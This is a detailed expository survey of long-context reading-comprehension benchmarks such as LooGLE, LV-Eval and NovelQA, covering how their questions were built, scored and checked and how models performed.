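By 2023, researchers had begun to combine NarrativeQA, QuALITY and other existing tests into larger collections with many kinds of task. ZeroSCROLLS, LongBench and L-Eval appeared that year, with inputs averaging about 8,000 to 10,000 words. LooGLE followed with documents about twice as long and used only recent texts. It also separated questions with evidence in one place from those with evidence thousands of words apart.

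### The collections of 2023

Shaham, Ivgi and colleagues (2023) compiled ten tasks with 4,378 items in total for *ZeroSCROLLS*, taking six of the tasks, including NarrativeQA and QuALITY, from their own earlier collection. Items average 10,392 words, but this is a little misleading because NarrativeQA's stories average 49,384 words and no other task averages more than 10,839. Without NarrativeQA, the average falls to about 5,400 words.

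Two of the new tasks require a model to use the whole input. In one, it reads 50 hotel reviews and estimates what percentage are positive. In the other, it puts shuffled summaries of a book's chapters back in order. Only GPT-4 beat random ordering, putting 60.5% of chapter pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by chance.

*LongBench* (2023) has 4,750 items, which average 6,711 words in English and 13,386 characters in Chinese. *LooGLE* gives a single figure of 8,120 words for it. The 21 tasks include questions about one or several documents, summarisation and code completion. *MiniLongBench* (2025), a low-cost benchmark, lists older datasets used for many of these tasks.

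L-Eval involved more checking by hand. An and colleagues wrote four of its 20 tasks from scratch and took 12 from older datasets, where they found many questions with no answer in the text. To find the faulty items, they had the language model Claude answer each question from the full document. They corrected or removed items where Claude's answer differed greatly from the reference answer, or where it found no answer in the text.

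In *Can Long-Context Language Models Understand Long Contexts?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced LooGLE in response to these collections. They objected that the texts were short compared with the newest context windows, that models might have seen the older texts in training, and that most questions could be answered from one sentence or paragraph.

The last objection is too strong for ZeroSCROLLS. Li and colleagues counted summarisation as its only task with widely spread evidence, but it also includes sorting chapters and counting positive reviews, which a model can't do from one paragraph. They argued that such aggregation tasks only require a model to find pieces of information and combine them, but that description also fits one of LooGLE's own question types.

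### Longer and newer documents

LooGLE has 776 documents: 516 scientific papers from arXiv, 105 Wikipedia articles and 155 film and television scripts. Each has more than 10,000 words, and the average is 19,367 words, or about 24,000 tokens. The scripts are the longest, averaging 28,483 words. Li and colleagues also considered books, but most of those that met their criteria were not free to use.

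LooGLE reports that many of its items exceed 100,000 words. By its own counts, the longest Wikipedia article has 46,250 words and the longest script 62,752, so only some of the scientific papers can be that long. LooGLE uses the scientific papers for summarisation and has no questions about them.

The documents date from 2022 or later, so most models from 2023 would not have trained on them. This reduces contamination, but a model may still know some of the answers because many of the Wikipedia articles cover old subjects, such as the growth of Barcelona. Later models are less protected, since those trained in 2026 may well have seen texts from 2022 and 2023. Li and colleagues described their collection process so that others could repeat it with newer documents, perhaps every year.

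### Short-dependency tasks and summarisation

Li and colleagues call a task "short dependency" if the answer comes from one sentence or paragraph, and "long dependency" if it requires several connected pieces of evidence from across the text. Short-dependency questions are therefore much like single-hop questions, while long-dependency questions are multi-hop questions whose evidence must also lie far apart.

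LooGLE has two short-dependency tasks. For the first, the team split the Wikipedia articles into segments and had GPT-3.5 write questions about each one. People then reviewed and edited the questions, producing a set of 1,951. One asks who worked with the Spanish architect José Luis Picardo on restoring buildings, and a single sentence in the article gives the answer, Fernando Chueca Goitia.

The second task has 2,880 items and resembles the CNN/Daily Mail test. For each item, GPT-3.5 summarized a segment of a script, and a program removed up to five names of people, places or organizations from the summary. The model under test has to fill the gaps using the full script, although the evidence lies within one segment.

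The third task is summarization, which LooGLE classifies as long-dependency. The model summarizes each of the 516 scientific papers, and the paper's abstract is the reference summary.

### Four types of long-dependency question

The remaining four tasks consist of 1,101 questions about Wikipedia articles and scripts.

Questions of the first type, multiple information retrieval, require several facts from different places in the text. One example is which architectural projects Picardo worked on. The reference answer lists a state-run hotel chain, the headquarters of a foundation in Madrid and an arena for horse-riding displays. The first and second are almost 8,000 words apart in the text. Each fact is easy to understand, but a model that misses one gives an incomplete answer.

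Computation questions also require arithmetic. For example, one asks how much Barcelona's population grew between the end of the 19th century and 1970. The article gives 400,000 for the earlier date and, more than 7,000 words later, 1,745,142 for 1970, so the answer is 1,345,142. The sentence with the 1970 figure also gives the population in 1950, which a careless reader might use instead.

In timeline reordering, the model must put a list of events in chronological order. One item lists four of Picardo's conversions of old buildings. The article describes them in the order Guadalupe (1963), Pedraza (1965), Sigüenza (1964) and Puebla de Alcocer (1969), so a model that follows the order of the text gets the answer wrong.

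Comprehension and reasoning questions have answers that the text does not state outright. One asks which event was the turning point in Barcelona's 19th-century territorial expansion. The reader has to compare several developments, including migration from the countryside and new railroads, and decide which mattered most. The reference answer is the demolition of the city walls and the handover of the fortress to the city. This is a reasonable reading of the article, but a historian could defend a different one.

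### How students wrote and checked the questions

Li and colleagues recruited students from leading Chinese universities to write the long-dependency questions for 140 of the documents. The students could not use ChatGPT or similar tools, even for reading. Each document went through three steps.

1. One student read the document, wrote five to ten questions with answers, and marked the evidence for each. No more than four questions could be of the same type. The instructions recommended at least 5,000 words between the earliest and the latest piece of evidence.
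2. A second student, who did not know who the first was, read the whole document and answered the questions without seeing the first student's answers. This student also reported questions that were unclear or had no definite answer.
3. The first student revised the questions and combined the two sets of answers into a final version.

The first step produced 1,137 questions. The second group of students objected to 206 of them, and 1,101 remained after revision. The students who wrote the questions had read the full text, unlike NarrativeQA's question writers, and had to look for evidence in widely separated parts of it, unlike QuALITY's. LV-Eval later reused some of their questions.

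Li and colleagues report 81.88% agreement between the students. This equals the share of the 1,137 questions that the second student did not object to, so it apparently measures how often a question was acceptable rather than how often two people gave the same answer. They also report no human score, so it is hard to know how many points even a careful reader would lose.

### Scores in 2023

Li and colleagues tested eight systems. For questions, GPT-4 judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer. For summaries, it gave a score from 0 to 100 for completeness, consistency, fluency and grammar. The table shows five of the models, and the number at the end of each name is the size of the context window in thousands of tokens.

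| Model | Short-dependency questions | Summarisation | Long-dependency questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT4-32k | 71.5 | 82.8 | 54.1 |
| GPT3.5-turbo-16k | 66.8 | 86.8 | 45.0 |
| GPT4-8k | 54.0 | 85.4 | 42.1 |
| ChatGLM2-6B-32k | 23.7 | 13.2 | 11.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B-32K | 3.2 | 7.6 | 4.2 |

GPT4-32k scored 17 points lower on long-dependency questions than on short-dependency ones. The summarisation score isn't comparable with either, because it is an average mark and the other two are percentages of correct answers. A fluent summary that leaves out an important result can still get a high mark, while an answer that misses one of several facts may count as wrong. For example, one question is about what a character called Guy did to improve his life, and the reference answer lists seven things. A judge that can only accept or reject answers can't properly mark one that gives five of them.

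The two open models with 32,000-token windows scored far below GPT4-8k, so a large window alone did not help much. Word-overlap scores were again unreliable. On short-dependency questions, GPT4-32k had a lower ROUGE-L than GPT4-8k (60.8 compared with 65.8), although the judge accepted far more of its answers. Li and colleagues attribute the lower ROUGE-L to GPT4-32k's longer answers.

LooGLE also tested how GPT4-32k's scores changed with the amount of text the model received. When a document was too long, LooGLE kept equal parts of the beginning and end and cut the middle.

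| Maximum input in tokens | Summarisation | Long-dependency questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| 8,000 | 82.8 | 38.3 |
| 16,000 | 82.8 | 47.6 |
| 24,000 | 83.2 | 50.6 |
| 32,000 | 82.8 | 54.7 |

The extra text made no real difference to the summaries. A scientific paper states its main points in the introduction and again in the conclusion, and this truncation method keeps both sections. LooGLE's summarisation task therefore doesn't show whether a model has read the whole paper, even though Li and colleagues count it as a long-dependency task.

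The evidence for the long-dependency questions can be anywhere in the text, so truncation often removes some of it. The average script has 36,412 tokens, and an 8,000-token input holds less than a quarter of that. The 16-point gain comes mostly from restoring missing evidence and is not a sign that models read better when given more text. Even the 32,000-token limit cuts off part of an average script, so some of the remaining errors probably have the same cause.

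### Conflicting results on timelines

In the LooGLE paper's table of judge scores, GPT4-32k scored 64.4% on timeline reordering, 61.3% on comprehension and reasoning, 43.6% on multiple information retrieval and 37.4% on computation. The other two GPT models also scored highest on timeline reordering. These results don't match Li and colleagues' statement that models did well on comprehension and on retrieving several facts, but poorly on timeline reordering and computation. They also write that even GPT4-32k hardly passed 40% on long-dependency questions, although its overall score was 54.1% and only computation was below 40%.

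The judge scores may be the less reliable of the conflicting results. Li and colleagues also checked the timelines with a program, which could not read 52.8% of GPT4-32k's answers because they were empty, had the wrong number of events or contained extra material. The judge must have accepted many of these answers to reach its score of 64.4%.

For the answers it could parse, the program calculated the fewest swaps of two events needed to produce the right order, which averaged 1.41. If 64% of these answers had been perfect, the others would have needed about four swaps each, but a list of four events never needs more than three. Some lists may have more than four events, and the parsed answers may have been worse than the rest. Still, the judge probably accepted some wrong orders, so the high timeline score is weak evidence that the task was easy.

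Telling the models to think step by step raised accuracy by about 20 points on timeline questions and 10 on computation questions, but made little difference to the other two types. This test covered a third of the long-dependency questions, and people marked the answers by hand. Many newer models reason in steps without being told to, so the 2023 scores on timeline and computation questions are especially out of date.

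The team also sorted wrong answers by cause. In multiple information retrieval, 31% of failures mixed irrelevant evidence with the right evidence, and 28% left out some of what was needed. In computation, 31% relied on figures or facts that were not in the text, and in another 20% the model answered that it had found nothing relevant. Even in comprehension and reasoning, the team attributed only 11% of failures to faulty or missing reasoning. Most of the difficulty for these models was in finding the right evidence, and giving them retrieved passages instead of the truncated text generally lowered their long-dependency scores.

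### LooGLE v2

An average LooGLE document now fits easily into the context window of a leading model. In October 2025, a team that included two of LooGLE's makers published a successor, *LooGLE v2* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025), with inputs about ten times as long. The team wrote programs that generate questions from court records, company accounts, game logs and computer code. The benchmark has 1,934 questions, with inputs that range from 16,000 to 2 million tokens and average about 250,000.

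The table lists the ten tasks, with the score of GPT-4.1, the best model in the original tests, in brackets.

| Domain | Texts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Recent US court cases with citations removed | Choose the missing law (69.4) or the missing earlier case (81.7) |
| Finance | Company annual reports from 2020 to 2024 | Calculate a financial measure (90.0), follow one over several years (48.0), compare companies (72.5) |
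| Games | Written logs of the shooting game Counter-Strike 2 and the survival game Crafter | Work out the surroundings (42.6), the players' behavior (71.3) or the rules (40.0) |
| Code | Python projects | Trace calls between functions (33.2), find the files that changed between two versions (65.9) |

Most answers are multiple choice or a single number, which counts as correct if it is within 5% of the right value. This avoids the problems of using a model as the judge. Programs generate the questions, so the team can replace the texts regularly to limit contamination.

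Some questions do require evidence from distant parts of the input. One asks which round of a Counter-Strike match ended in the same kind of victory as round 3. The log does not include the kind of victory, so the model has to work it out from the last events of each round. Other questions need only nearby evidence. One asks for a measure of the drug company Eli Lilly's ability to pay its short-term debts, which requires three figures that normally appear on the same balance sheet. Another type asks during which ten steps a Crafter player was asleep, and a model can check each option by reading just those steps. The length of the input therefore does not reliably indicate how far apart the evidence is.

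GPT-4.1 scored 59.2% overall, followed by o3-mini with 43.2% and DeepSeek-R1 with 41.9%. These gaps partly reflect window size. GPT-4.1 can take in a million tokens and DeepSeek-R1 only 64,000, so truncation removed most of an average input for DeepSeek-R1. On tracing function calls, however, o3-mini scored 42.3% with a window one fifth the size of GPT-4.1's, while GPT-4.1 scored 33.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

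Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOUT*, tested newer systems on a sample of 500 questions. GPT-4.1 scored 56.8%, close to its original result, so the sample seems about as hard as the full benchmark. In their own system, SCOUT, Claude Sonnet 4.5 searches the text for keywords, reads promising passages and writes down useful facts with their locations. It then answers from these notes alone. Claude Code, a programming assistant, can also search files.

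| System | Overall (%) | Law | Finance | Games | Code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SCOUT | 78.7 | 86.7 | 80.6 | 88.9 | 61.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.5 | 87.5 | 79.4 | 48.1 | 60.0 |
| Claude Code | 63.4 | 61.2 | 77.0 | 76.2 | 41.2 |
| GPT-5.1-chat | 58.6 | 76.7 | 66.7 | 51.7 | 40.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.5 | 62.0 | 45.7 | 38.8 | 26.0 |

SCOUT's lead over Gemini 3 Pro comes almost entirely from the games, since the two score within two points of each other in every other domain. He and colleagues generated the game logs from fixed sentence patterns, so the logs describe every bomb planting in Counter-Strike in nearly the same words, and one keyword search finds them all. Wording is rarely this repetitive in ordinary prose, so SCOUT's advantage might be much smaller on LooGLE's articles and scripts.

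The 36-point gap between SCOUT and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own also calls for some caution. Sonnet alone processed about 101,000 tokens per question, compared with 274,000 for Gemini, so it probably never received much of the text. SCOUT could search the full text and used only about 30,000 tokens per question. These models all date from 2025, and the best models of late 2026 may well score higher.

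## LV-Eval: the same questions at five input lengths

For LV-Eval, Yuan and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University and the company Infinigence-AI, kept each question and its evidence the same and changed the amount of text around them. When Li and colleagues shortened LooGLE's inputs, they also removed some of the evidence, so the lower scores did not show whether length itself was a problem. Comparing short documents with long ones does not isolate the effect of length either, because different documents have different questions.

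### How each question gets five inputs

Every question has one or more supporting documents that contain the evidence. The team added distractor documents one at a time until the total reached about 16,000 words, then shuffled all the documents and numbered them as passages. They did the same for 32,000, 64,000, 128,000 and 256,000 words. For Chinese text, they counted characters instead of words.

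Most of the distractors come from the same collection as the question and originally accompanied questions that the team did not select. If a question is about a Wikipedia article, that article is therefore surrounded by other Wikipedia articles that are similar in style but cover other subjects.

In two of the datasets, hotpotwikiqa and dureader, the pieces of evidence also tend to lie further apart in longer inputs, because a question has several supporting documents and the team scattered them among the distractors. Questions taken from LooGLE have a single supporting document, which the team kept whole, so the distance between pieces of evidence stays the same. Those documents have at least 10,000 words each, so they make up most of a 16,000-word input but only a small part of a 256,000-word one.

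LV-Eval has 11 datasets, six in English and five in Chinese. Nine adapt existing questions, and the other two are new versions of the needle test. The last column shows which datasets also include confusing facts and replaced keywords.

| Dataset | Language | Questions | Source | Further changes |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| **Single-hop** | | | | |
| loogle-SD | English | 160 | LooGLE's short-dependency questions | None |
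| cmrc | Chinese | 200 | CMRC 2018, questions about Wikipedia articles | Replaced keywords |
| multifieldqa-en | English | 101 | LongBench | Both |
| multifieldqa-zh | Chinese | 133 | LongBench | Both |
| factrecall-en | English | 1 | New needle question | Both |
| factrecall-zh | Chinese | 1 | New needle question | Both |
| **Multi-hop** | | | | |
| loogle-MR | English | 139 | LooGLE's multiple information retrieval | None |
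| loogle-CR | English | 99 | LooGLE's comprehension and reasoning | None |
| hotpotwikiqa | English | 124 | HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, questions that link Wikipedia articles | Both |
| dureader | Chinese | 176 | DuReader, a Chinese reading test | None |
| lic | Chinese | 197 | Multi-document questions translated from English | Confusing facts |

Yuan and colleagues report 1,729 question-answer pairs and 8,645 inputs. But the number of pairs includes each needle question 200 times, once for each position where they hid the evidence, so there are only 1,331 different questions. The overall score is a plain average of the 11 datasets, so the two needle questions determine almost a fifth of it.

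The division into single-hop and multi-hop is not entirely firm. In an earlier version of their paper, Yuan and colleagues listed lic as single-hop.

### One question through the three steps

The English needle question asks which scientist is widely regarded as the founder of modern physics, and the original answer was Albert Einstein. Yuan and colleagues changed the material in three steps.

1. **Mixing documents.** They put a short biography of Einstein into text from old English books. In one sample, it interrupts a novel in which old Jack Linden praises his landlord, Mr. Sweater. They made 200 versions at each length, with the biography at evenly spaced positions.
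2. **Inserting confusing facts.** GPT-4 wrote two passages that resembled the biography but did not answer the question. One was about a pioneer of modern astronomy and the other about a founder of modern mathematics. GPT-4 had named the astronomer Albert Einstein as well, which contradicted the biography, so a human checker changed the name. The team then inserted the passages at random places in the text.
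3. **Replacing keywords.** Human checkers changed Einstein's name to Ludwig Beethoven, both in the biography and in the reference answer. In the finished sample, the astronomer is David Beckham and the mathematician is John Beverley.

The model now reads that Ludwig Beethoven devised the formula E=mc² and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921, so the correct answer is "Ludwig Beethoven". A model that relies on memory will answer "Albert Einstein" and get no credit. A model that reads carelessly may pick Beckham, whose passage also mentions contributions to physics.

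In a more typical example of confusing facts, from the team's instructions to GPT-4, the question is about the price limit for building sections A, B and C of a ring road around the city of Wuzhou. One confusing fact gives the price for the same sections in Fuzhou, and the other gives the price for sections D, E and F in Wuzhou. A search for "ring road" and "price" would find all three figures, so the model has to check the city and the sections.

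Five master's students did the checking. Two reviewed the confusing facts for 557 questions in three days, and teams of two to five worked through 1,924 keyword replacements in about the same time. Yuan and colleagues told them to prefer words without synonyms, because an overlooked synonym would leave the old fact in the text. The students can't have read all the finished inputs, which contain hundreds of millions of words, so some contradictions may remain.

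Replacement can also cause errors that have nothing to do with the length of the input. A model may answer "Einstein" because the claim that Beethoven was a physicist contradicts its training data. Yuan and colleagues count this as a failure to follow the prompt's instruction to rely only on the text, which is a fair rule for a reading test.

### A score that checks for keywords first

To keep wrong answers from scoring well on F1, Yuan and colleagues had people mark the keywords in the reference answers of most datasets. They then scored each model's answer in two stages.

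1. Find the share of the keywords that occur in the answer. If this keyword recall is not above 0.4 in English or 0.2 in Chinese, the score is zero.
2. If it is above the threshold, remove filler words such as "of" and "in" from both answers and calculate F1 from the rest.

Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with a question whose reference answer is "In the McDonald's participant". The strange wording evidently comes from keyword replacement. The answer "In the KFC's participant" would score 0.67 on ordinary F1 but now scores zero, because it lacks the keyword "McDonald's". "In the McDonald's outlander" contains the keyword, but its score falls from 0.67 to 0.5 because "in" no longer counts as a match.

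The new score handles wrong answers better than it handles correct paraphrases. For the invented question about why Marlow Pumps' revenue fell, the reference answer is "a strike at the Leeds factory" and the keyword is "strike". The score for the wrong answer "a fire at the Leeds factory" falls from 0.75 to zero, as it should, but the score for the correct answer "workers in Leeds walked out" also falls, from 0.22 to zero. Adding an explanation to a correct answer lowers its score too, because the extra words reduce its precision.

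Two Chinese datasets have different scoring rules. Both exclude filler words, but cmrc, which has short answers, uses F1, while dureader, which has long answers, uses ROUGE-L.

### The highest score a small window allows

Yuan and colleagues checked their scoring method with a calculation. Suppose the evidence for a single-hop question is equally likely to be anywhere in an input of length L_d, and the model's context window has length L_m. If the input is longer than the window, truncation keeps a fraction L_m / L_d of it, which is also the probability that the evidence is kept.

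A model that always answers correctly when it sees the evidence, and never otherwise, has an expected score of

ceiling = 100 × L_m / L_d,

or 100 if the whole input fits. For a model with a 32,000-token window and an input of 256,000 words, the ceiling is about 100 × 32 / 256 = 12.5. This is approximate, since the window is measured in tokens and the input in words.

The needle test suggests that the approximation is good. On a version with replaced names but no confusing facts, ChatGLM3-6B-32k, a small open model with a 32,000-token window, scored 100, 98.5, 49.5, 25 and 13 at the five lengths. The formula gives 100, 100, 50, 25 and 12.5. The model found the fact nearly every time the fact was within its window.

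Scores well above the ceiling must come from memory, guessing or lenient marking. The table shows ChatGLM3's cmrc score under each version of the scoring method.

| Input length | Ceiling | Plain F1 | With keywords | With keywords and without filler words |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 16,000 | 100 | 66.5 | 57.7 | 51.2 |
| 32,000 | 100 | 60.0 | 52.2 | 46.3 |
| 64,000 | 50 | 38.7 | 28.9 | 20.7 |
| 128,000 | 25 | 31.8 | 21.1 | 14.2 |
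| 256,000 | 12.5 | 26.4 | 15.5 | 8.4 |

At the longest input length, the model's plain F1 score was more than twice the maximum it could have earned from the text. Checking for keywords removed most of the excess, but the score fell below that maximum only when filler words no longer counted. The table doesn't quite match the paper's description of the method, because Yuan and colleagues write that they marked no keywords for cmrc.

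A score below the ceiling may still be inaccurate, because an overly strict scoring method could also produce it. At 16,000 words the corrections lowered the score by 15 points, although the ceiling at that length is no evidence that plain F1 was too high. Comparing the new scores with human marks would have been a better test.

The formula also applies only to questions with one piece of evidence. If a question needs two pieces at independent, random positions, the chance that both survive is the square of L_m / L_d, or 1.6% in this example. Multi-hop scores can therefore fall much faster than single-hop scores once an input exceeds the window, even if the model reads equally well in both cases.

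### Did replacement and confusing facts work?

To measure the effect of replacing keywords, Yuan and colleagues asked models the hotpotwikiqa questions without supplying the text, which is called a closed-book test. They chose these questions because models have probably seen the Wikipedia articles behind them.

| Model | Original questions, no text | Changed questions, no text | Changed questions, 16,000 words | Changed questions, 256,000 words |
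|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Yi-6B-200k | 16.1 | 6.1 | 23.6 | 2.0 |
| ChatGLM3-6B-32k | 12.2 | 5.0 | 17.0 | 6.7 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 3.5 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 0.8 |

Replacement removed more than half of the points Yi and ChatGLM3 could score without reading the text. The remaining five or six points may come from lucky guesses or partial matches. Yi scored lower with 256,000 words of text than with none.

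When the models had the text, replacement lowered their scores by about 10 points at 16,000 words. Yi fell from 33.3 to 23.6 and ChatGLM3 from 27.1 to 17.0. Memory could account for most of this, since the closed-book scores fell by 10 points for Yi and 7 for ChatGLM3. But some of the drop may have occurred because arbitrary substitutions can make sentences harder to understand.

LongChat-7B, another small model with a 32,000-token window, is the clearest case. On the English needle question with Einstein's name left in, it scored 85.8 at 256,000 words, almost seven times the ceiling. It scored 7.0 when the name was replaced. The model had evidently given Einstein's name from memory in most of its earlier answers.

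The effect of confusing facts varied by dataset. To isolate it, the team inserted the facts without replacing keywords. At 16,000 words, ChatGLM3's score fell from 41.5 to 32.0 on multifieldqa-en and from 44.8 to 33.2 on the Chinese version. On hotpotwikiqa, it fell only from 28.5 to 27.1, and at 32,000 words it was higher with confusing facts than without them. That dataset has only 124 questions, so changes of this size may be chance.

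The difference may arise because a multi-hop question gives the model more ways to rule out a false lead, which may resemble one piece of evidence without connecting to the other. But the two datasets also differ in several other ways, and these results can't separate the causes.

ChatGLM3, the strongest model, lost 9.5 points on multifieldqa-en, while the others lost between 0.5 and 4.9. Yuan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be more easily confused. But weak models have fewer points to lose, and ChatGLM3 lost 23% of its original score, compared with 24% for LongChat and 28% for Yi. By that measure, it was affected no more than those two.

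Confusing facts also matter less in long inputs. At 256,000 words, ChatGLM3 scored about 6 on multifieldqa-en with or without them. Truncation often removed the confusing facts along with the evidence, and the score was already too low to fall much further.

### A harder needle test

In Kamradt's needle test, a model only has to find the hidden fact. The confusing facts and replaced names in LV-Eval are meant to make the model also check what the passage says. The table shows ChatGLM3's scores at 16,000 words, a length that fits in its context window.

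| Version of the needle test | English | Chinese |
|---|---:|---:|
| No changes | 100 | 63.2 |
| Confusing facts only | 100 | 81.6 |
| Replaced names only | 100 | 91.8 |
| Both | 91.5 | 0 |

At this length, neither change lowered accuracy on its own, although Yuan and colleagues write that either one does. In Chinese, the model scored higher with one change than with none. Only the combination made the test harder, perhaps because each change alone leaves the model an easy way to answer. If Einstein's name is still there, the model can ignore the false leads and answer from its training. If the names have changed but there are no false leads, the model can easily find the answer because Beethoven is the only scientist in the book.

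The Chinese score then rose from zero to 12.5 at 64,000 characters, although a longer input should be harder. Truncation probably explains this, since it sometimes removed a confusing passage and left the right one. Llama-3-8B had the same weakness at the shortest length, where it answered "Beckham" every time in Chinese but only 32% of the time in English.

Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that a model's resistance to confusion can differ between languages, which may be true. But each language has only one question, and the two are not equally difficult. The Chinese passages imitate the classical style of the novel around them, so part of the difficulty may be the old-fashioned language. Larger models also varied widely. At the shortest length, Qwen2.5-72B scored 98.5 in English and 83.0 in Chinese, while Llama-3.1-70B scored 85.2 and 17.0. Two hundred positions give a precise result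 for one passage, but little evidence of how a model would handle another.

### Single-hop and multi-hop scores

At 16,000 words, Qwen2.5-72B averaged 57.6 on single-hop questions and 24.1 on multi-hop ones across all the datasets. Without the two needle questions, the single-hop average is 41.1.

The three LooGLE datasets allow a fairer comparison because their questions come from the same benchmark and have no confusing facts or replaced keywords. The scores below are again for 16,000-word inputs.

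| Model | Short-dependency (single-hop) | Multiple information retrieval (multi-hop) | Comprehension and reasoning (multi-hop) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.3 | 23.6 | 30.1 |
| Moonshot-v1-128k | 59.8 | 20.6 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58.1 | 19.1 | 20.3 |
| ChatGLM3-6B-32k | 41.8 | 15.8 | 14.4 |
| GPT-4-8k | 27.0 | 12.2 | 12.7 |

Every model scored less than half as much on the multi-hop questions. GPT-4's low scores are partly due to its 8,000-token window, which could not hold even the shortest inputs, but the top three models in the table could process them in full.

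Part of the gap may come from the scoring method. A reference answer that lists several facts or explains a cause can be worded in many ways, and F1 penalizes each difference in wording. When a model graded the answers to LooGLE's original questions, the gap for GPT4-32k was only 17 points, compared with 33 to 40 points for the three leading models here. The models and inputs differ, but the contrast suggests that LV-Eval's scores overstate how much harder the multi-hop questions are.

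Some of the failures are clearly reading errors. One question asks when the director of the film *Nallavan Vazhvan* died. Passage 30 names the director as P. Neelakantan, and passage 15 says that Palaniyaandi Neelakantan died on 4 November 2003. Llama 3 answered 9 December 1988, the date a Spanish film actor in passage 27 died. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the abbreviated first name kept the model from connecting passages 30 and 15.

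### Whether padding is a fair test

Someone who gives a model a 256,000-word text usually wants it to follow an argument or a story through the text. People seldom ask about one article and include hundreds of unrelated ones. LV-Eval's longest inputs don't test whether a model can follow a long text, because answering the questions requires no more of the text than it does at 16,000 words. The extra text only makes the evidence harder to find.

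Padding about other subjects is also fairly easy to discard. In *Dynamic Chunking and Selection for Reading Comprehension of Ultra-Long Context*, Sheng, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3-8B, which has an 8,000-token window, on six of LV-Eval's English datasets. They split each 16,000-word input into chunks and selected those most relevant to the question, using either a standard measure of similarity in meaning or a small classifier they had trained.

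| What Llama-3-8B received | Single-hop | Multi-hop |
|---|---:|---:|
| The input without selection | 18.3 | 13.7 |
| Chunks selected by similarity | 33.1 | 18.6 |
| Chunks selected by the classifier | 32.9 | 20.4 |

Plain similarity search raised the single-hop score by 80%, as much as the trained classifier did. This shows that a simple search could often find the right passage among the distractors. Some of the gain came from recovering evidence that would not have fit in the context window, so the increase doesn't measure how much distraction from the padding alone had lowered the score. Scores on multi-hop questions rose less, since a search has to find every piece of evidence they need.

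Confusing facts are meant to make such searches harder, and there is some sign that they do. With the classifier, the score rose from 21.3 to 45.1 on loogle-SD, which has no confusing facts, but only from 18.2 to 23.7 on multifieldqa-en, which has them. However, the score on the needle question, which also has confusing facts, almost doubled.

LV-Eval's inputs are artificial, but they control for question difficulty in a way that whole books and reports can't. A 200,000-word novel and a 20,000-word story have different questions, so a lower score on the novel may only mean that its questions are harder. If a model answers an LV-Eval question correctly at 16,000 words and wrongly at 128,000, the question's difficulty can't be the reason. Where the shuffling placed the evidence could still explain a single such case, but it affects an average over many questions much less.

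LV-Eval is useful for testing whether irrelevant text makes a model's answers less accurate, as it might when someone gives the model a whole folder of files and only one is relevant. Its scores are a poor guide to how well a model would understand one long book. Loong, which appeared later in 2024, avoids padding its inputs with irrelevant text by asking questions that need every document.

*100-LongBench* (2025) tries to use more realistic material while still controlling input length. It also adds a measure that separates a model's ability to handle long inputs from its baseline ability. Dividing a model's LV-Eval score at 256,000 words by its score at 16,000 gives a rough version of this measure. The result is 54% for Qwen2.5-72B and 23% for ChatGLM3.

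### Later use

Sheng and colleagues used LV-Eval to compare ways of selecting text for models with small context windows, and its fixed questions suit that purpose well. They mistakenly describe its length levels in tokens instead of words, which makes the inputs sound shorter than they are. LOOM-Scope, a toolkit for testing language models, also includes LV-Eval. Its *LVEval* page lists the benchmark under reasoning, although six of the benchmark's 11 datasets are single-hop.

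The published scores are mostly out of date. The best models that Yuan and colleagues tested are from 2024, and the team left out GPT-4-128k and GPT-4o because of the cost of a full run, which takes about 700 million tokens. Context windows of a million tokens can now hold the longest inputs, so truncation no longer limits the leading models' scores.

LV-Eval's questions, inputs and answers are all public, so contamination is a growing concern. Yuan and colleagues warn that someone could train a model on them to get a high score. Such a model might also learn the altered facts, including that Ludwig Beethoven won the Nobel Prize in Physics. Replacing keywords protects the test from what models knew before it was published, but not from later training on the changed texts.

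## NovelQA: questions about complete novels averaging over 200,000 tokens

*NovelQA* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2024) uses complete English novels, so each input is one connected text, whereas LV-Eval pads its inputs with unrelated documents. The novels average more than 200,000 tokens, over three times the length of an average NarrativeQA story. The question writers had read the books.

### The books and where their evidence lies

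NovelQA has 2,305 questions about 89 books. The team took 65 public-domain books from Project Gutenberg and bought the other 24, which are still in copyright. The books span several periods and styles, and include *Les Misérables*, *Murder on the Orient Express* and *Dubliners*, which is a collection of short stories.

The novels vary widely in length. A book needed at least 50,000 words, or about 67,000 tokens, to qualify, and the shortest input has 65,876 tokens, less than a third of the average.

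Much of the evidence also comes early. The question writers recorded 3,666 pieces of evidence, and Wang and colleagues located 3,532 of them in the texts. About 75% lie within the first 100,000 tokens, 18.4% lie beyond 130,000, and 6.4% lie beyond 210,000. One reason is that a quarter of the evidence comes from the first tenth of a book, where the author introduces the characters. Answering a NovelQA question therefore often requires reading far fewer than 200,000 tokens, even when the book is that long.

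### How students wrote the questions

Most of the question writers were university students of English literature, and the rest were keen readers of English novels. They chose books they already knew well and typically wrote 20 to 30 questions about each. Every question came with an answer and supporting evidence, which could be quotations or a written explanation of the reasoning.

Annotators wrote about half of the questions by filling in templates, such as "How many times has <a character> done <something> in the novel?" For the other half, they could ask any difficult question they liked.

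To design the templates, the team first tested GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 for weaknesses. Both models struggled with information spread over several chapters and with details that do not matter to the main story, so many templates ask about these. The students also read some of GPT-4's answers before they started. NovelQA's questions are therefore probably harder for these models than those an ordinary reader would ask about a novel.

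Three of the researchers checked the questions, removed those that depended on opinion, and kept 79.4% of the total. Students then tested the remaining questions by answering multiple-choice versions for books they had read but not written about. Agreement was 0.946 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance.

Writing the questions cost about $3,500, or roughly $1.50 per finished question, compared with $9.10 for QuALITY. It was cheap because the students already knew the books and could write five or six questions an hour.

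### Three complexity classes and seven aspects

Each question has one label for complexity and one for subject, which Wang and colleagues call its aspect. The complexity labels are single-hop (42.8% of questions), multi-hop (35.0%) and "detail" (22.2%). Detail questions are about facts too minor to affect the rest of the plot, such as how many candles a servant lit for a dinner in *Les Misérables*.

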